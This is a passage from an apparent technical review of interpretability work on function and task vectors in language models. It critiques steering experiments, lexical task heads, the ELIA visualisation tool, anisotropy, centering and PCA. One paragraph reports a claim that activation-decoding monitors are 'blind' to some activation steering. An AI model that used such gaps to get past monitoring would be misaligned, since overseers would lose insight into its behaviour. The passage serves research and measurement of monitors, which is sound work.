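This could work if each vector is the sum of a selection part and a transformation part. The right-hand side is then (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy), which simplifies to last + capital. Geometrically, the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. The calculation fails if the model represents "capital of the first item" as something other than the sum of its parts.

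The table compares the composed vector with a vector extracted from prompts for the full task. These scores include queries the model gets wrong when given examples, which the main injection tests exclude.

| Task | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, extracted | GPT-J, composed | Llama 2 13B, extracted / composed | Llama 2 70B, extracted / composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-Capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.91 / 0.94 |
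| Last-Capitalize-First-Letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.68 |
| Last-Capitalize | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Last-Product-Company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.34 |
| Last-Present-Past | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Last-Singular-Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Last-Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.43 / 0.47 |
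| Last-English-French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.17 |

On Last-Capital, GPT-J did almost twice as well with the composed vector as with ten examples. It must therefore be able to pick out the last country and recall its capital, and some of its errors with the examples must come from failing to infer the task.

The result doesn't hold for every model. In Llama 2 13B, the composed Last-Capital vector was half as accurate as the extracted one. Composition failed for translation in all three models, but the extracted translation vectors were also poor, so composition is not the only problem. In Llama 2 70B, the composed vector matched or beat the extracted one on all eight tasks.

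Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may be separate mechanisms, each with its own trigger. This would be more convincing with a control that tests the First-Capital vector alone and counts how often it produces the last country's capital. The last country is closest to the point where the model answers, so a vector that only triggered the country-to-capital step might often produce that country's capital anyway. The control would show how much the subtraction contributes.

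### Steering where the lens finds no answer

Nadaf used the logit lens to explain why steering sometimes fails. He hypothesized that injecting a vector would fail on tasks where the answer could not be read from any of the model's layers. The study tested mean-difference vectors rather than Todd's function vectors.

There were 12 tasks:

- **Word relations:** antonyms, synonyms and hypernyms (the category a word belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog")
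- **Facts:** capital cities, English to Spanish, and the typical colour of an object
- **Grammar:** past tense and plurals
- **Characters:** capitalisation, first letter and spelling a word backwards
- **Rewriting:** reversing the sentiment of a sentence

Each task had eight templates in four styles. The antonym templates included "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =", "What is the antonym of {X}?" and "Antonym relation: {X} maps to". The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, for a total of 72 combinations of task and model. Nadaf also applied each vector to the other seven templates for its task, and found that the cosine similarity between vectors barely predicted how well they transferred.

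To measure steering, Nadaf added the vector to 50 zero-shot prompts and let the model generate up to five tokens (three for first letters and ten for sentiment). On most tasks, the output counted as correct if it contained the answer anywhere. To measure readability, Nadaf ran zero-shot prompts without the vector and applied the lens to the last token's hidden state after each layer. The answer counted as readable at a layer if its first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Nadaf considered steering or readability successful if its rate exceeded 10%, using the best layer for the lens.

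| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The results contradicted the hypothesis. Steering worked in ten cases where the lens did not reveal the answer, and failed in only three where it did. Even when both worked, steering was most effective at layers before the answer became readable.

Nadaf also decoded the vectors themselves. Vectors with over 90% steering accuracy on the past tense and plurals decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any item in the task, depending on the model. This measure is strict, since a plural noun missing from the dataset counts as wrong, but the fragments are clearly not plural nouns. Nadaf describes the finding as a replication of Todd's, although most of Todd's vectors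 did decode to the right kind of word. Both studies found that a vector can work without decoding to anything sensible. The difference in readability may come from the models or from how the vectors were built, since a mean difference includes MLP outputs and the outputs of every head.

#### Two stronger readers

The logit lens often fails in early layers because the model may not yet encode information in the form its output step uses. Nadaf therefore repeated the readability test with two trained methods.

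A tuned lens first translates the hidden state into the form used at the last layer, then applies the ordinary lens. Nadaf used a restricted version,

T(h) = (1 + δ) ⊙ h + c

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and training adjusts δ and c at each layer to bring T(h) as close as possible to the final hidden state of the same run. This check started from 14 unreadable cases instead of ten, and made only one readable: first letters in Llama Instruct, which rose from 4.7% to 12.8%.

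The other method was a probe, a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the hidden state. Nadaf trained it on 80% of each task's inputs and tested it on the rest. A probe can score well by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf added a control task, following a 2019 proposal by Hewitt and Liang. For the control task, Nadaf trained an identical probe on the same hidden states with the answers reassigned at random. The answer counted as readable only if the real probe ranked it in the top ten on at least 10% of prompts and beat the control probe by at least five percentage points.

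The table shows the original ten cases. The steering scores are for each task's best template.

| Task and model | Accuracy without vector | Accuracy with vector | Logit lens | Probe | Control | Readable to the probe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Llama Base | 3% | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% | No |
| Colour, Gemma Instruct | 6% | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% | No |
| Colour, Mistral Instruct | 2% | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% | No |
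| First letter, Llama Base | 17% | 46% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% | No |
| First letter, Llama Instruct | 27% | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% | Yes |
| First letter, Gemma Instruct | 41% | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% | Yes |
| Capital, Llama Base | 8% | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Capital, Mistral Instruct | 2% | 54% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Hypernym, Llama Base | 4% | 40% | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% | Yes |
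| Synonym, Mistral Instruct | 9% | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% | No |

The five cases that the probe could not read are weaker evidence than Nadaf believes. Nadaf regards them as the strongest evidence that steering works through information no decoder can find. But the colour task has only about eight possible answers, so ten guesses cover nearly all of them, and a good probe would score about the same as a bad one. Scoring only the top guess would be more informative.

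The synonym case has a different problem. The probe has to learn each answer token during training, so it is unlikely to get a held-out word right if it has never seen that word's answer. This probably explains why it scored 0% on plurals in both Gemma models, while the simple logit lens reached 80% and 90%. Because the probe, supposedly the stronger method, missed answers that the logit lens found, its failure on synonyms is weak evidence about what the hidden state contains.

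### What the gap measures

Nadaf concludes that these vectors encode "computational instructions" that the model carries out through pathways the lens can't detect, but the data also allow for less interesting explanations.

The counts depend on the scoring rule. Under the stated rule, steering works if its mean accuracy over the eight templates exceeds 10%, but the published counts appear to use accuracy on the best template. Hypernyms in Llama Base, for example, averaged 8.5% and still count as a success. Applying the stated rule to Nadaf's own tables gives nine cases of steering without readability and eight of readability without steering, which removes most of the asymmetry. Three of those eight are also doubtful because they are sentiment tasks, where the lens only had to distinguish positive from negative, so guessing would pass a 10% threshold.

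A more basic problem is that the main comparison takes the steering score from a run with the vector and the lens score from a run without it. In seven of the ten cases, the model answered fewer than 10% of prompts correctly without the vector, so there was probably no correct answer for the lens to decode. The tuned lens has the same limitation. Its target is the final state of the unsteered run, so a perfect translation would only reveal the wrong prediction at an earlier layer. Its restricted form also can't mix entries of the hidden state, so it couldn't undo a rotation if one were hiding the answer.

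Nadaf also applied the logit lens to steered runs. On object colours in Mistral Instruct, adding the vector made the answer readable, raising the lens score from 1.2% to 91.8%. On first letters in Llama Base, the score never exceeded 3.5% at any layer, and the capital-city task in the same model gave a similar result. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write the answer into the hidden state, while those in Llama and Gemma change how attention heads or MLPs behave in ways the lens does not reveal.

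But at the last layer, the lens performs exactly the calculation that produces the model's next-token probabilities. If the model's text contains the answer but the last-layer lens does not rank it in the top ten, the two measures must be scoring different things. The model may write something else first, such as "the city of", and reach the answer a few tokens later. It may also begin the answer with a different token from the one being checked. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front, and Nadaf looked up first letters only in the form without the space.

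The first-letter task shows this mismatch even without steering. Gemma Instruct answered 41% of the unsteered prompts correctly, but the lens found the answer on at most 8.1% of prompts at any layer. The text scoring may also be too lenient on this task. It apparently ignores capitalisation, so a model that repeats "apple" would get credit for the letter A. The probe's success in Gemma would make sense if the lens was tested on the wrong token, because a trained probe can learn to match the model's usual token for a letter with the one Nadaf chose.

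A better test would apply the lens to the steered run at the position just before the answer and accept any token that could begin the answer. If the answer were still unreadable in the middle layers but clear at the end, the vector would be starting a computation that finishes in the late layers, and no hidden pathway would be needed to explain the result.

The study also provides limited evidence about instructions because every prompt names the task, so the vector adds only what the examples contribute. Part of that contribution may be a cue to reply immediately with a single word. Both Mistral models got only 2% of antonyms right without the vector and at least 74% with it, and they probably understood the question even without it. Injecting another task's vector into the same prompts would show whether the improvement depends on the task. Nadaf's baselines were prompts with no examples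 and prompts with five.

In the ICML 2026 abstract, Nadaf warns that monitoring tools that decode activations into words are "blind" to this kind of steering in widely used models. The decoded vectors do support a narrower warning against judging a vector's purpose or quality by the words it decodes to.

### Heads that name the task

Some task representations can be read as words. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* identifies "lexical task heads" by applying the logit lens to each attention head's output and looking for words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of one head in layer 16 decodes to "cities" on prompts about capitals and to "companies" on prompts about who makes a product. Other heads give "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. On English-to-French prompts, several heads give "French", whereas Todd's translation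 vector in GPT-J decoded to nonsense.

To identify these heads, the researchers wrote a list of descriptive words for each of 17 tasks. A head counted as lexical for a style of prompt if at least one of its top ten decoded tokens was on the task's list for at least 10% of the prompts in that style. On average, 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same for instructions and for examples. This overlap is much larger than the one Davidson and colleagues found for function-vector heads, though using the same word list for both styles makes agreement more likely. Simple copying can't explain it, because the layer-16 head decodes to "cities" even on a prompt such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain that word.

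The heads also affect the answer. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over prompts for a task, scaled up the averages, and added them to zero-shot prompts that the model had answered incorrectly. Averages from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not have the same effect. Strengthening the lexical heads also caused more of the later "retrieval heads", which decode to answers, to produce the right one. This is direct evidence that the model first represents the task and then uses that representation to find the answer.

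Lexical heads are only part of the mechanism, accounting for 10% to 90% of performance depending on the task. They are largely separate from the function-vector heads, so their readable outputs do not reveal what a function vector contains. The researchers selected lexical heads because their outputs are readable, and acknowledge that this method would miss any head that represents the task in another form.

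Even readable words don't always show whether the vector encodes an instruction or a kind of answer. "Opposite" names a relation, but "city" and "French" describe what the answer should look like. The effect also depends on how strongly the heads are amplified. When the researchers moderately amplified the "Python" heads while the model was writing JavaScript, it switched to Python code 90% of the time, but with too much amplification it just repeated the word "Python".

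## Placing a prompt among semantic categories

When a vector doesn't decode to readable words, an experimenter can compare it with activations from prompts of a known kind. If a new prompt's activation most resembles those from prompts about capital cities, the model may represent the new prompt as a request for a capital. Eidt and Feldhus built this comparison into ELIA, a tool they presented at the computational-linguistics conference EACL in March 2026. ELIA places a user's prompt among 120 semantic categories, such as country capitals, spam detection and continuing a story.

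### The recipe

1. Write several example prompts for each category. ELIA has five per category, in a dataset that covers English and German, and sorts the categories into six broad "function types".
2. Run the model on every example and save one activation from each run. ELIA uses OLMo-2 7B and saves the last token's hidden state after the last layer.
3. Average the saved activations within each category.
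4. Run the model on the new prompt and save its activation from the same place.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the new activation and each category's average, and rank the categories.
6. Draw a map of the prompt and the categories with principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces each long vector to a few coordinates.

The first three steps take 600 runs in ELIA, but only once. After that, each new prompt needs a single run.

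The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Dividing by both lengths makes the similarity depend only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every entry of a vector doesn't change its similarity to any other vector.

Eidt and Feldhus call these averages function vectors, but they are category vectors, not sums of outputs from heads chosen for their causal effect. A high score means only that two activations are similar.

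### Why raw similarities run high

The vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, −1, −1) share a large first entry and differ only in the two small ones. The first two have a dot product of 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the mean of all three vectors, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1).

| Pair | Raw cosine | Cosine after subtracting the mean |
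|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.99 | 0 |
| First and third | 0.98 | −0.71 |
| Second and third | 0.98 | −0.71 |

The three vectors are nearly identical by their raw scores, but without the part they share, the first two are perpendicular and the third points largely away from both.

Activations in language models have a large shared part of this kind, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it by averaging the cosines between the hidden states of words picked at random from different sentences. If the hidden states pointed in all directions equally, the average would be about zero. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) points out that similarities as high as those in transformers would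 be very unlikely among random vectors with no preferred direction.

Newer models show the same pattern. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) covers 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. At the layers examined, the average cosine between random hidden states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

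The size of the shared part accounts for these numbers. Adler and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, then compared the length of the overall mean with the typical distance of a token's average from it. If that distance is r times the length of the mean, and the individual departures point in unrelated directions, two token averages have a cosine of about

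1 / (1 + r²)

In GPT-2's middle layers, r is about 0.8, which gives an estimated cosine of about 0.6. In the last layer, r falls to 0.30 and the estimate rises to 0.92. Both estimates are in line with Ethayarajh's measurements. In the last layer of Gemma-2 2B, r is 0.66 and the estimated cosine is 0.70, so the effect varies between models.

A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In Ethayarajh's example, a word's hidden states in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, but if random pairs of words average 0.99, the word's hidden states are less alike than those of randomly chosen words. To correct for this, Ethayarajh measures the random-pair average at each layer and subtracts it from the scores. ELIA would need its own baseline, since the random-pair average depends on both the model and the layer.

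#### A few very large entries

Part of the shared direction comes from a few entries in the hidden state. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) splits the cosine into each entry's contribution and finds that these "rogue dimensions" dominate the similarity between any two tokens. In GPT-2, Adler and colleagues counted ten of the 768 entries whose typical size at some layer was more than 15 times the median.

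One remedy is to rescale every entry to the same variance so that none dominates, but this can remove information as well as noise. Adler and colleagues measured the share of variation among hidden states that depends on the token at each position, with and without rescaling. At GPT-2's input, rescaling raised the share from 0.40 to 0.90, so the large entries had obscured a clear pattern. In an early layer of Gemma-2 2B, rescaling lowered it from 0.52 to 0.32, because the large entries there helped to distinguish the tokens.

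### Subtracting the mean

Centering subtracts a shared average m from both vectors before computing the cosine:

cos(p − m, c − m)

Here p is the new prompt's activation and c is a category vector. Unlike Ethayarajh's correction, which subtracts the same number from every score at a layer, centering can change which category ranks first. Suppose the mean is (10, 0, 0), the prompt's activation is (10, 1, 0), and two of the categories are as follows:

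| Category vector | Raw cosine with the prompt | Centered cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A: (10, 3, 0) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| B: (10, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Category A departs from the mean in exactly the same direction as the prompt, but further. Category B departs in a somewhat different direction but is closer to the prompt. When the departures are small and perpendicular to the mean, the raw cosine is approximately

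1 − d² / (2‖m‖²)

where d is the distance between the two vectors. Ranking by raw cosine is then almost the same as ranking by distance. That is a reasonable way to compare activations, but it favours categories whose averages lie near the overall mean. A vague or mixed category could rank high for many unrelated prompts for this reason alone.

ELIA's published recipe uses the plain cosine. There is some evidence that centering would help, from Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They describe each activation x in a set of similar texts as a sum,

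x = αf + b + v

where f is what the texts have in common, α is its strength, b is an offset present in all the model's activations, and v is specific to one text. Averaging over many texts cancels most of v but leaves b. They estimate b by averaging activations over a sample of general training text, then subtract it.

One experiment averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and read each genre's average with the logit lens. Without centering, all three averages gave the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centering, the fantasy average gave "enchanted" and "magical", science fiction gave "humankind" and "interstellar", and sports gave "victorious" and "triumph".

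Centering also made the vectors more effective when injected. Jorgensen and colleagues tested layer-average vectors on Todd's six main tasks in GPT-J. At layer 15, centering raised zero-shot accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, with most of the gain coming from capital cities and translation into French. But centering did not improve accuracy at every layer, and the degree of anisotropy didn't seem to predict which layers would improve.

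*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared vectors for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Centering raised the correlation over all pairs from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, in one type from 0.455 to 0.375. The study kept the raw vectors because it needed to compare groups of the same type. ELIA has a similar problem because it has to distinguish neighbouring categories, such as country capitals and next items, as well as broad types. Testing raw and centered scores on new prompts with known categories would show which works better.

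#### What a centered score is relative to

After centering on the mean of the category vectors, the centered vectors c̃ₖ add up to zero. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) derives a useful consequence by expanding the squared length of that sum:

0 = ‖Σ c̃ₖ‖² = Σ ‖c̃ₖ‖² + Σ c̃ⱼ · c̃ₖ

where the last sum runs over all pairs with j ≠ k. If all K centered vectors have the same length, their average pairwise cosine must be exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever they represent. For 120 categories this is about −0.008.

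Centering brings the average cosine among cluster centers close to zero for almost any set of clusters, so a value near zero doesn't show that the categories are well separated. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centering reduced this average from 0.362 to 0.002 in the small model Pythia-160m. The drop shows how much the shared direction had inflated the raw scores.

A new prompt's dot products with the centered category vectors also add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one is positive. The prompt will therefore seem to match something, even if it belongs to none of the 120 categories. To judge whether its top score is meaningful, an experimenter can compare it with the top scores of unrelated text run through the same procedure. Adding or removing categories also changes the centered scores, because it moves the mean.

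### What the map leaves out

PCA subtracts the mean from the vectors, then finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones and captures the most remaining variation. These directions are called principal components. A three-dimensional plot shows each vector's position along the first three and omits the rest.

This can hide differences between vectors, as the three vectors from the earlier example show. After centering, their first component points along (0, 1, 1) and holds 75% of the variance. The first two vectors are perpendicular but have exactly the same position on this component, 0.71. Only the second component, which holds the other 25%, separates them.

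ELIA's PCA map discards far more information, since the hidden state of OLMo-2 7B has 4,096 entries and 120 category vectors can differ in up to 119 independent directions. A prompt that appears in the middle of a cluster may be far from it in a direction the map doesn't show. The categories closest to the prompt on the map can also differ from those ranked closest by raw cosine similarity, because PCA subtracts the mean and raw cosine similarity doesn't.

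It helps to report how much of the variance the three components explain, but a plot that captures most of the variance can still lose important distinctions. Holmström and colleagues found layers in several models where two components explained 98% of the variance. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of ten languages a hidden state came from. It did no better than chance using only those two components, but was right 96–99% of the time using only the discarded directions. Other models spread their variance much more widely, and one with 4.5 billion parameters needed 1,702 components to reach 98%.

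Variance can also be a poor guide to what a model uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the top components showed clear clusters for the easy feature, while the hard one was not visible.

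Prompts may cluster for reasons other than their task. ELIA's dataset contains English and German prompts, some written as questions and others as unfinished sentences. Either difference could account for one of the plot's three axes. Colouring the points by language, and then by final token, would be a quick way to check.

### The worked example: "The capital of France is"

Eidt and Feldhus demonstrate ELIA on the prompt "The capital of France is". The tool placed the prompt in the "Abstractive Tasks" cluster, with high scores for the categories "Next Item" and "Country Capitals". They take this as a sign that the model's internal state matches a general factual completion task.

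The "Country Capitals" score is hard to interpret because the same prompt is one of that category's five examples, so its own activation makes up a fifth of the average it is compared with. Even if the five examples had nothing in common, with centered activations that were perpendicular and equally long, each would have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with their average. A new prompt whose centered activation was perpendicular to all of them would score zero.

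Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this kind of error circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to define a measure and to test it. A leave-one-out test avoids it by removing the prompt from the average before computing the score. If x is the prompt's activation and c is the average of all five examples, the average of the other four is

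(5c − x) / 4

Repeating this for all 600 examples would show how often a prompt's own category ranks first. Random guessing would succeed about once in 120 attempts. If the category also contains close variants such as "The capital of Italy is", the test should leave out every example with the same wording, not just the prompt being tested.

The high score for "Next Item" has a different possible explanation, which is the way the prompt ends, especially since ELIA takes its activations from the last token. Like the test prompt, that category's examples, such as "The number following 5 is" and "After 'Monday' comes", stop where the answer should begin, and the first also ends in "is". Rewriting the prompt as "What is the capital of France?" would be a simple check. If the "Next Item" score fell sharply, the original match was probably due to the form of the sentence.

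#### Categories made by hand

Eidt and Feldhus chose the categories and their grouping into types by hand, and some of the boundaries are debatable:

| Function type | Category | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractive Tasks | Country capitals | What city serves as the capital of Japan? |
| Multiple Choice QA | Geography questions | What is the longest river in the world? |
| Abstractive Tasks | Next item | The number following 5 is |
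| Multiple Choice QA | Maths questions | What is 15 multiplied by 8? |

The two geographical prompts are both short factual questions without answer choices, yet they belong to different types. If the model represented them in the same way, ELIA would show a prompt falling between two types, which would reflect the taxonomy more than any uncertainty in the model. A match with "Abstractive Tasks" is also hard to interpret because that type includes capitals, translation into German and the next item in a sequence. Clustering scores, which measure how well a set of labels fits the activations, are one way to test such a grouping.

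Some of the examples also lack the text the task needs. The spam category includes "Is this message spam?" without a message, and a category for finding names includes "Extract all person names mentioned" without a text. The model can't perform the task on these prompts, so the category vectors probably represent how the request is worded and may differ from the model's state when it classifies a real message.

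#### The choice of the last layer

The last layer may be a poor place to compare prompts. Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's representations of unrelated words are most similar in that layer. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three models on a large set of tests of text representations. An intermediate layer, often near the middle of the network, did better than the last one on nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%.

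These results don't identify the best layer in OLMo-2 7B. To find it, an experimenter could run the leave-one-out test at every layer, choose the layer with the highest accuracy on some of the prompts, and report that layer's accuracy on the others.

### Checking the written explanations

ELIA accompanies each chart with an explanation written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that processes images as well as text. The model then breaks the explanation into separate factual claims. A program compares the numerical claims with the data behind the chart, and the model judges whether vaguer claims, such as "early layers handle syntax", are plausible given the data.

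| Subject of the explanation | Data used for the check | Claims verified |
|---|---|---|
| Placement on the PCA map | Positions of the cluster centers | 23 of 24 |
| Function types | Similarity rankings, recomputed from the activations | 47 of 47 |
| Categories | Similarity rankings, recomputed from the activations | 44 of 48 |
| Layer evolution | Activation norms (lengths) and changes between layers | 36 of 36 |

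Altogether, 150 of 155 claims (97%) passed, compared with 181 of 204 (89%) for ELIA's attribution charts, which show how much each input token influenced the output. The perfect scores are less precise than they appear, because even if the claims were independent, 47 successes out of 47 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Claims from the same explanation are not independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

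Using one model to write and judge the explanations also risks shared errors. Eidt and Feldhus try to limit this risk with fixed rules, programmed comparisons and settings that make the model's judgments repeatable, but repeatable judgments can still be wrong. In an example from the page on circuits, the model verified an explanation's claim that high activation levels suggest strong confidence in the output. It did so on the grounds that late layers generally combine information into a final result, without testing whether high activations go with confident predictions.

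More fundamentally, the check compares the text with the plotted data, so it can't show whether the plot captures how the model works. If someone swapped the labels "Country Capitals" and "Spam Detection" in the stored data, ELIA would generate a statement that "The capital of France is" resembles spam detection, and the check would verify it because it matches the ranking.

Testing the mechanism requires changing the model's activations. Eidt and Feldhus did this for ELIA's circuit analysis, where disabling the features they identified changed the output probability much more than disabling random ones. A similar test for categories would have to use activations from a layer before the last, because the last layer has no layers after it to carry out a task.

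### The student study

Eidt and Feldhus also tested ELIA with 18 undergraduate computer-science students, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. The students used all three of the tool's pages, which took about an hour, then rated them and answered three multiple-choice questions on each.

Raters liked the PCA map. Its median rating for clarity was 5 out of 5, while the attribution heatmap's median rating for ease of use was 3. The difference in ratings between the pages was statistically significant (p = 0.006), although the Kruskal–Wallis test used here assumes that each group of ratings comes from different people. A clear plot isn't necessarily accurate, and this one is easy to read partly because it leaves out all but three dimensions.

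Average scores on the questions were 0.95 for novices, 0.98 for intermediate users and 1.00 for experts. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the tool lowered the barriers to understanding for less experienced users.

The study is too small to support that conclusion. With 18 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience could have made a considerable difference. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that small samples often miss real effects. The questions may also have been too easy to separate the groups, since even the novices got almost everything right.

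It is also unclear how much the written explanations helped. Many students relied on the person running the session for context, and no comparison group saw the charts alone. Giving half the students the charts without explanations, and asking harder questions about new prompts, would measure the explanations' effect more directly.

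## Checking whether vectors group by task or by prompt format

Prompts for the same task often share wording. If every antonym prompt asks for "the opposite of" a word and every plural prompt asks for "the plural of" a word, their activations will form two clusters even if the model represents only the wording. ELIA's categories have this weakness, as does any map of activations in which each task has its own style of prompt.

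An experimenter can separate task from format by writing every task in every format. Vectors that represent the task should then be similar for the same task across formats, while vectors that represent the format should be similar for different tasks in the same format.

### Putting a number on a grouping

Suppose an experimenter extracts four vectors, for antonyms and plurals in an open-ended and a multiple-choice format, and finds these cosine similarities:

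| | Antonym, open | Plural, open | Antonym, choice | Plural, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Plural, open | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Antonym, choice | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Plural, choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The silhouette score compares an item's average distance to the rest of its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

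The silhouette score, s, runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means tight, well-separated groups. With 1 minus the cosine as the distance, grouping the four vectors by format gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.95 for each vector, so s is 0.89. Grouping them by task gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.55, so s is −0.39.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) starts with a clustering algorithm, which sorts the vectors without seeing any labels. The index then counts n, the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a label, and compares it with the number E that chance would produce:

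ARI = (n − E) / (½(c + l) − E)

Here c is the number of pairs that share a cluster, l is the number that share a label, and E is c × l divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, an algorithm set to find two clusters would put the open-ended vectors in one and the multiple-choice vectors in the other. Two of the six pairs then share a cluster and two share a label, so E is 0.67. With format labels, n is 2 and the ARI is 1, which is perfect agreement. With task labels, n is 0 and the ARI is −0.5, which is below the score of 0 expected by chance.

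Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, tests for grouping without a clustering algorithm. The experimenter lists the similarity of every pair of vectors, makes a second list with a 1 for each pair that shares a task and a 0 for every other pair, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. In the example, the correlation is 0 for pairs that share a task and 0.87 when the second list marks pairs that share a prompt format instead.

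The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't apply here, because pairs that share a vector are not independent. A better control is to shuffle the labels among the vectors many times and count how often a shuffled labelling scores at least as high as the real one. Four vectors can form two pairs in only three ways, so a third of all shuffles would reproduce the format score of 0.87. The example is therefore too small to show anything.

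Shuffling the task labels doesn't control for prompt format. If each task has its own wording, vectors that group only by wording will still match the real task labels better than shuffled ones. Separating the effects of task and format requires testing every task in every format.

### Seven concepts in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues used such a design with seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes (rain → wet), translation, the past tense and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Open-ended prompts have five examples, and the answer is a word. Multiple-choice prompts have three examples with four options each, and the answer is the letter of the right option. Each combination of concept and format has 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama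 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

One ranking of each model's attention heads used average indirect effect (AIE), averaged over all three formats. The other used representational similarity analysis (RSA), scoring each head by how well the similarities among its outputs matched a list of same-concept pairs. Only about 14% of the pairs share a concept, so even a head that made every same-concept pair more similar than every other pair would score about 0.60.

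Summing the outputs of the top AIE heads on a prompt gives a function vector for that prompt. Opiełka and colleagues call the corresponding sum for the top RSA heads a concept vector.

The function vectors grouped by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. The vectors still grouped by format when the researchers rewrote the multiple-choice prompts to call for a word instead of a letter, so the difference in answer type can't be the only reason for the grouping.

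Changing the language of a prompt has a smaller effect than changing its format. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of the Llama models, found that function vectors from open-ended prompts grouped by concept across languages. Vectors from multiple-choice prompts formed a separate cluster, with antonyms and categories mixed together. The claim that function vectors for one concept are perpendicular across formats therefore applies mainly to multiple choice.

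Concept vectors grouped by concept in all three formats, though they still carried some information about format, with an average cosine of 0.55 within a format. The grouping by concept is partly expected, because the researchers selected the heads for it. A stricter test would choose the heads on some concepts and measure the grouping on others.

The table shows how many heads the two rankings share. The last column gives the number that two random sets of 100 heads would share on average.

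| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The highest-scoring heads on the two measures hardly overlap, but the top 100 on each share about three to seven times as many heads as chance would give. So heads that matter for the answer are more likely than average to group by concept.

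#### Wrong answers and missing concepts

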